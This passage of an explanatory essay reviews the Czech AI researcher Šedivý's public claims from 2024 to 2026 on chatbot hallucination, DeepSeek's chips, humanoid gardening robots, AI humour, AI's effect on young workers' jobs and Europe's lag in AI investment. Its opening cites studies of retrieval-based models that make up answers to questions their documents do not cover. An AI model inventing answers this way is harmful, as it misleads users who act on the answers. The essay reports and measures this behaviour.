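Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts but still invent answers when there are none to find. In one configuration, Qwen3 235B scored about 89% overall but made up answers to 23% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents. A customer who tests a chatbot only on questions the manual answers would miss this.

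Hallucinations have become less common in legal applications, but they still occur. The best system in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) combined GPT-5 with BM25, a search method that matches words rather than meaning. Only 1.5% of its claims about European data protection law were hallucinations, but because each answer contained many claims, 20.1% of the answers included at least one. On the other set of questions, 8.33% of answers included a hallucination.

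Šedivý's comparison is therefore more accurate than his word "only". A model with retrieved documents usually answers more accurately than the same model alone, and recent ones are much more likely to decline questions they can't answer. Such a model still needs a rule for when to decline, and someone has to test that rule with questions the documents don't cover. His demonstrations at the forum, where managers used voice commands to ask what had happened in a region during the past week, may well have worked. But Mikes (2025), in *Krasne lzi a draha pravda*, slides about Seznam's own assistant, quotes a Palantir executive's warning that a "charismatic prototype" is easy to build with LLMs but a dependable product is hard to build.

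### Hallucination as an opportunity

On 27 November 2024, probably within weeks of the forum post, Šedivý spoke at a Prague conference called Why Not to Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence. According to CIIRC's summary, *Why not be afraid of artificial intelligence?*, he considered hallucination an opportunity for new discoveries rather than an obstacle. The summary does not quote him or include an example.

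The idea is reasonable for research. A model that proposes only what its sources already contain won't suggest a new material or an unexpected line of proof, and a scientist can tolerate many wrong suggestions if they are easy to test. But the idea doesn't apply to most of the products Šedivý had been showing. Someone connecting a water pipe doesn't need a new idea, and usually finds out that an instruction was wrong only after following it.

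## 2025 and 2026: robots, humour, jobs and Europe's position

In 2023 Šedivý mostly explained how chatbots work. By 2025 journalists were also asking what AI would do to the economy and Europe, and in March 2026 Czech Television asked him about war. Editors choose the subjects of their programmes, so the shift may reflect their interests more than his. The evidence is also thinner than for 2023, because the broadcasts are documented by little more than a headline and his institute's summaries.

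### The Paris summit and DeepSeek's chips

ČT24 interviewed Šedivý in its studio in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. CIIRC CTU's one-sentence announcement of the interview doesn't include his opinions. The summit took place on 10 and 11 February, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). *Zpráva o AI pro jaro 2025*, by the Czech commentator Zandl (2025), lists the summit's main subjects as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation, ethics and international standards. Sixty-one countries signed a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*.

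Around the same time, Šedivý commented on computer chips, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model so good that American technology shares fell. The *prg.ai newsletter #48* (2025), from a Prague AI association, paraphrases him as saying that DeepSeek's chips are designed for operations with large vectors and matrices and can do little else. He added that they need specialised programming, where the American chipmaker Nvidia has an advantage because of CUDA, its system for programming its own chips.

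A matrix is a table of numbers. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. With a vector of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a matrix of four parameters, the calculation is:

y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂
y₂ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂

Neither line depends on the other's result, so a chip can calculate both at once. GPT-3 needs roughly 175 billion multiplications and about as many additions for each token it writes. A graphics chip has thousands of small arithmetic units to share this work, while an ordinary processor has far fewer.

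"Little else" is too strong, if that is how he put it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800 chips, and chips of that family also run physics and chemistry simulations, though they are poor at work in which each step has to wait for the one before. His point about CUDA was sound, because programmers had been writing software for it since 2007 and much of that software needs changes to run on a competitor's chips. Petr Baudiš, co-founder of the Czech firm Rossum, stressed DeepSeek's own contribution in the same newsletter, saying that the company had used many techniques to keep its chips calculating without delays.

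### A humanoid in the garden

In autumn 2025 Šedivý was a guest on Tomáš Poláček's podcast, Host Reportéra. CIIRC CTU quotes him in the headline of its post, in translation, as "looking forward to having a humanoid weed my garden in a few years". "A few years" means about 2028 to 2030, so it's too early to say whether he was right. He may also have meant it as a cheerful wish rather than a forecast.

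Carmakers have already tried humanoid robots in factories. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has tested Apollo, made by the American company Apptronik, for jobs such as bringing parts to production line workers.

Weeding a garden is harder for a robot than working on a production line. On the line, car parts have known shapes, the floor is level, and engineers can decide where the boxes stand. In a garden, weeds change from week to week, a young one can look much like a carrot seedling, and pulling too hard leaves the root in the soil.

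A robot would also have to be very reliable to work among vegetables. Suppose it handled each plant correctly 96% of the time and its mistakes were independent. Its chance of handling 17 plants without a mistake would be 0.96¹⁷, or about one half. In a bed with 200 weeds, it would make about eight mistakes. A missed weed doesn't matter much, but a robot that might pull up the tomatoes needs supervision, which takes time its owner could spend weeding.

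Developers train many robots partly in simulation, but this is of limited help here. Simulations don't reproduce mud getting into a robot's joints, and they only approximate friction and contact, which matter a lot when pulling a root out of wet soil.

Czech engineers showed George, a humanoid with a human torso and wheels instead of legs, at the Brno engineering fair in 2026. Its developers want it to operate machines, sort components and work in logistics, according to Radiožurnál's *Lidský trup a místo nohou kola* (2026). They think it would be most useful in places that are dangerous for people, such as toxic or contaminated sites. An employer can justify an expensive robot there much more easily than a household can for weeding.

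Weeding doesn't require a humanoid. Tertill, a small wheeled robot that the American company Franklin Robotics introduced in 2017, cuts down any plant short enough to pass under its body and turns away from taller ones, so the gardener puts wire guards around seedlings. A humanoid is attractive because it could also carry the watering can and then load the dishwasher, but that is a much more ambitious goal than the one in the headline.

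### Whether AI can make a good joke

The podcast's description, which CIIRC CTU reproduces, includes the claim that AI "will never learn to make good jokes" and will at best come up with an original one unintentionally. The writer doesn't attribute this to Šedivý and may have included it mainly to set up the next line, that the episode itself is funny, "even if sometimes unintentionally". It isn't safe to count the claim as Šedivý's opinion.

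One might expect language models to be bad at jokes, because a punchline has to surprise people and pre-training teaches a model to find likely continuations. Early ChatGPT fitted this expectation. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from it and found that more than 90% were the same 25 jokes.

But models did better when researchers compared them with people. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) had American adults rate jokes by GPT-3.5 and by ordinary people, and the model's jokes were rated at least as funny. Its satirical headlines did about as well as those written by professionals at The Onion. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) found that meme captions written by a model alone had the highest average ratings, although people working alone wrote the funniest individual captions.

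If a good joke is one that strangers find as funny as an ordinary person's, "never" was already wrong by 2024. Matching the best human comedians is a higher standard, and these studies tested only short written jokes from models that are now old. Ratings can't settle the part about intention, which is the same dispute as Emily Bender's over whether a program without intentions can mean anything.

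### Jobs

On 7 March 2026 Šedivý appeared on ČT24's economic commentary programme Události, komentáře z ekonomiky. The topics were AI on the modern battlefield and whether the current economic model would survive the rise of AI. CIIRC CTU published a five-point summary, but none of the points concerns the battlefield, so his opinion of military AI is undocumented.

A week earlier, *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had described how viral "doomsday essays" were alarming Americans about AI and their jobs. Šedivý was calmer, if the summary is accurate. He expected a significant effect on the labour market, where some professions may gradually disappear or change substantially while new kinds of work appear. The summary names no professions and gives no date, so almost any outcome would fit the forecast.

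There was already some evidence by then. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, even after allowing for problems that affected a whole firm.

That figure compares two groups and doesn't mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in both groups starts at 100 and the less exposed group rises to 110, the more exposed group ends 13% lower, at about 96, so its employment has fallen. If the less exposed group rises to 125 instead, the more exposed group ends at about 109, so its employment has grown.

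Young people can also lose out without any layoffs, because a firm that keeps its headcount steady hires fewer people when fewer leave. If a firm of 100 normally replaces ten people a year but only six leave, it hires only six. That 40% fall in hiring is felt by people looking for their first job.

AI isn't to blame for every drop in youth hiring, since a weak economy also makes employers cautious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. This fits the word "gradually" in Šedivý's forecast better than it fits the doomsday essays. Their study doesn't show how many new jobs AI has created, or whether the people who lost out could get them.

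People who expect new jobs to appear usually argue from history. The Czech Fiscal Council (Národní rozpočtová rada) points out in *Umělá inteligence nám práci nevezme. Změní ji* that farming once employed a large part of the population. Machines and better fertilisers allowed far fewer people to grow far more food, and the others moved into different work. Someone who had counted only the existing jobs would have wrongly predicted a catastrophe. This is a good argument against the idea that work will run out. But the move out of farming took generations, and jobs that appear over decades are little help to a 23-year-old who can't find a first job this year.

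Šedivý advised adapting. According to the summary, companies and employees who don't learn new skills and work with modern technology may lose competitiveness. He develops such technology for companies, so he has an interest in giving this advice, although it is reasonable for people who already have a job. It may help beginners less. They are often the quickest to take up new tools, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline among the young. If employers give AI the simple tasks that juniors used to learn on, juniors who are willing to adapt will still lack that experience.

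### Europe behind the United States and China

The summary's most specific claim is that Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI because both have much larger investments and strong technology companies. This is the only point that CIIRC CTU attributes to Šedivý by name.

He is right about the United States. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put American private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. In the same year American institutions produced 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. The investment figures give weaker support to his claim about China, although they leave out government money. China's lead over Europe is clearer in the models. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese.

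European governments have been trying to catch up. France presented a plan for €109 billion of AI investment around the time of the Paris summit. The European Commission wants five "gigafactories", very large data centres full of graphics chips, and the Czech Republic is interested in hosting one, as Czech Technical University reported in May 2026. A smaller project, the Czech AI Factory, had already started in Ostrava on 12 May. It will include a new supercomputer and advisory centres in Prague and Brno, and will be open to companies, public institutions and researchers.

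Šedivý's institute, CIIRC, has a stake in this. When the Czech consortium of six partners won European support in October 2025, Czech Technical University described CIIRC as significantly involved. His statement that Europe invests too little is well supported, but it also helps the case for public money that his employer receives. A shared supercomputer addresses only the first of his two reasons. It gives small firms computing power they couldn't otherwise afford, but it doesn't make any of them a company like Google.

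Europe also buys most of its advanced AI chips from American companies. In January 2025 the US government announced export limits that covered the Czech Republic. The *prg.ai newsletter #48* reported that Jiří Háze, a microelectronics specialist in Brno, feared for Czech ambitions in AI, while Petr Plodík of the computer supplier M Computers answered that the country imported only a fraction of its allowance. The US government withdrew the limits that May, before they took effect, but the episode showed that money alone might not be enough for Europe to catch up.

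Šedivý's colleague Tomáš Mikolov put more of the blame on the Czech Republic itself. In the same newsletter, he criticised its approach to AI as full of empty phrases and missed opportunities, and called for a change of system and mindset.

### Regulation and the question of a changed opinion

Many people in Czech AI blame European regulation for the lag. The Czech government has pressed for simpler rules, and its deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, presented specific proposals in Brussels in late 2025, according to the *prg.ai newsletter #55* (2025). The summary of Šedivý's interview lists regulation, security and ethical use among the issues society will need to address, but doesn't link regulation to the lag. Addressing regulation could mean stricter rules or simply better ones.

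This sounds more cautious than his 2023 complaint about people who stress only the risks, but the written record doesn't show that he changed his mind, because it doesn't include his answers to the same question in both years. Someone could make that complaint and still want rules. He also wrote it himself, at the end of a lecture for people who build chatbots, whereas CIIRC CTU condensed the later statement from his answers on a programme about the economy. Even an optimist would probably mention disappearing professions if a presenter asked whether the economic model will survive.
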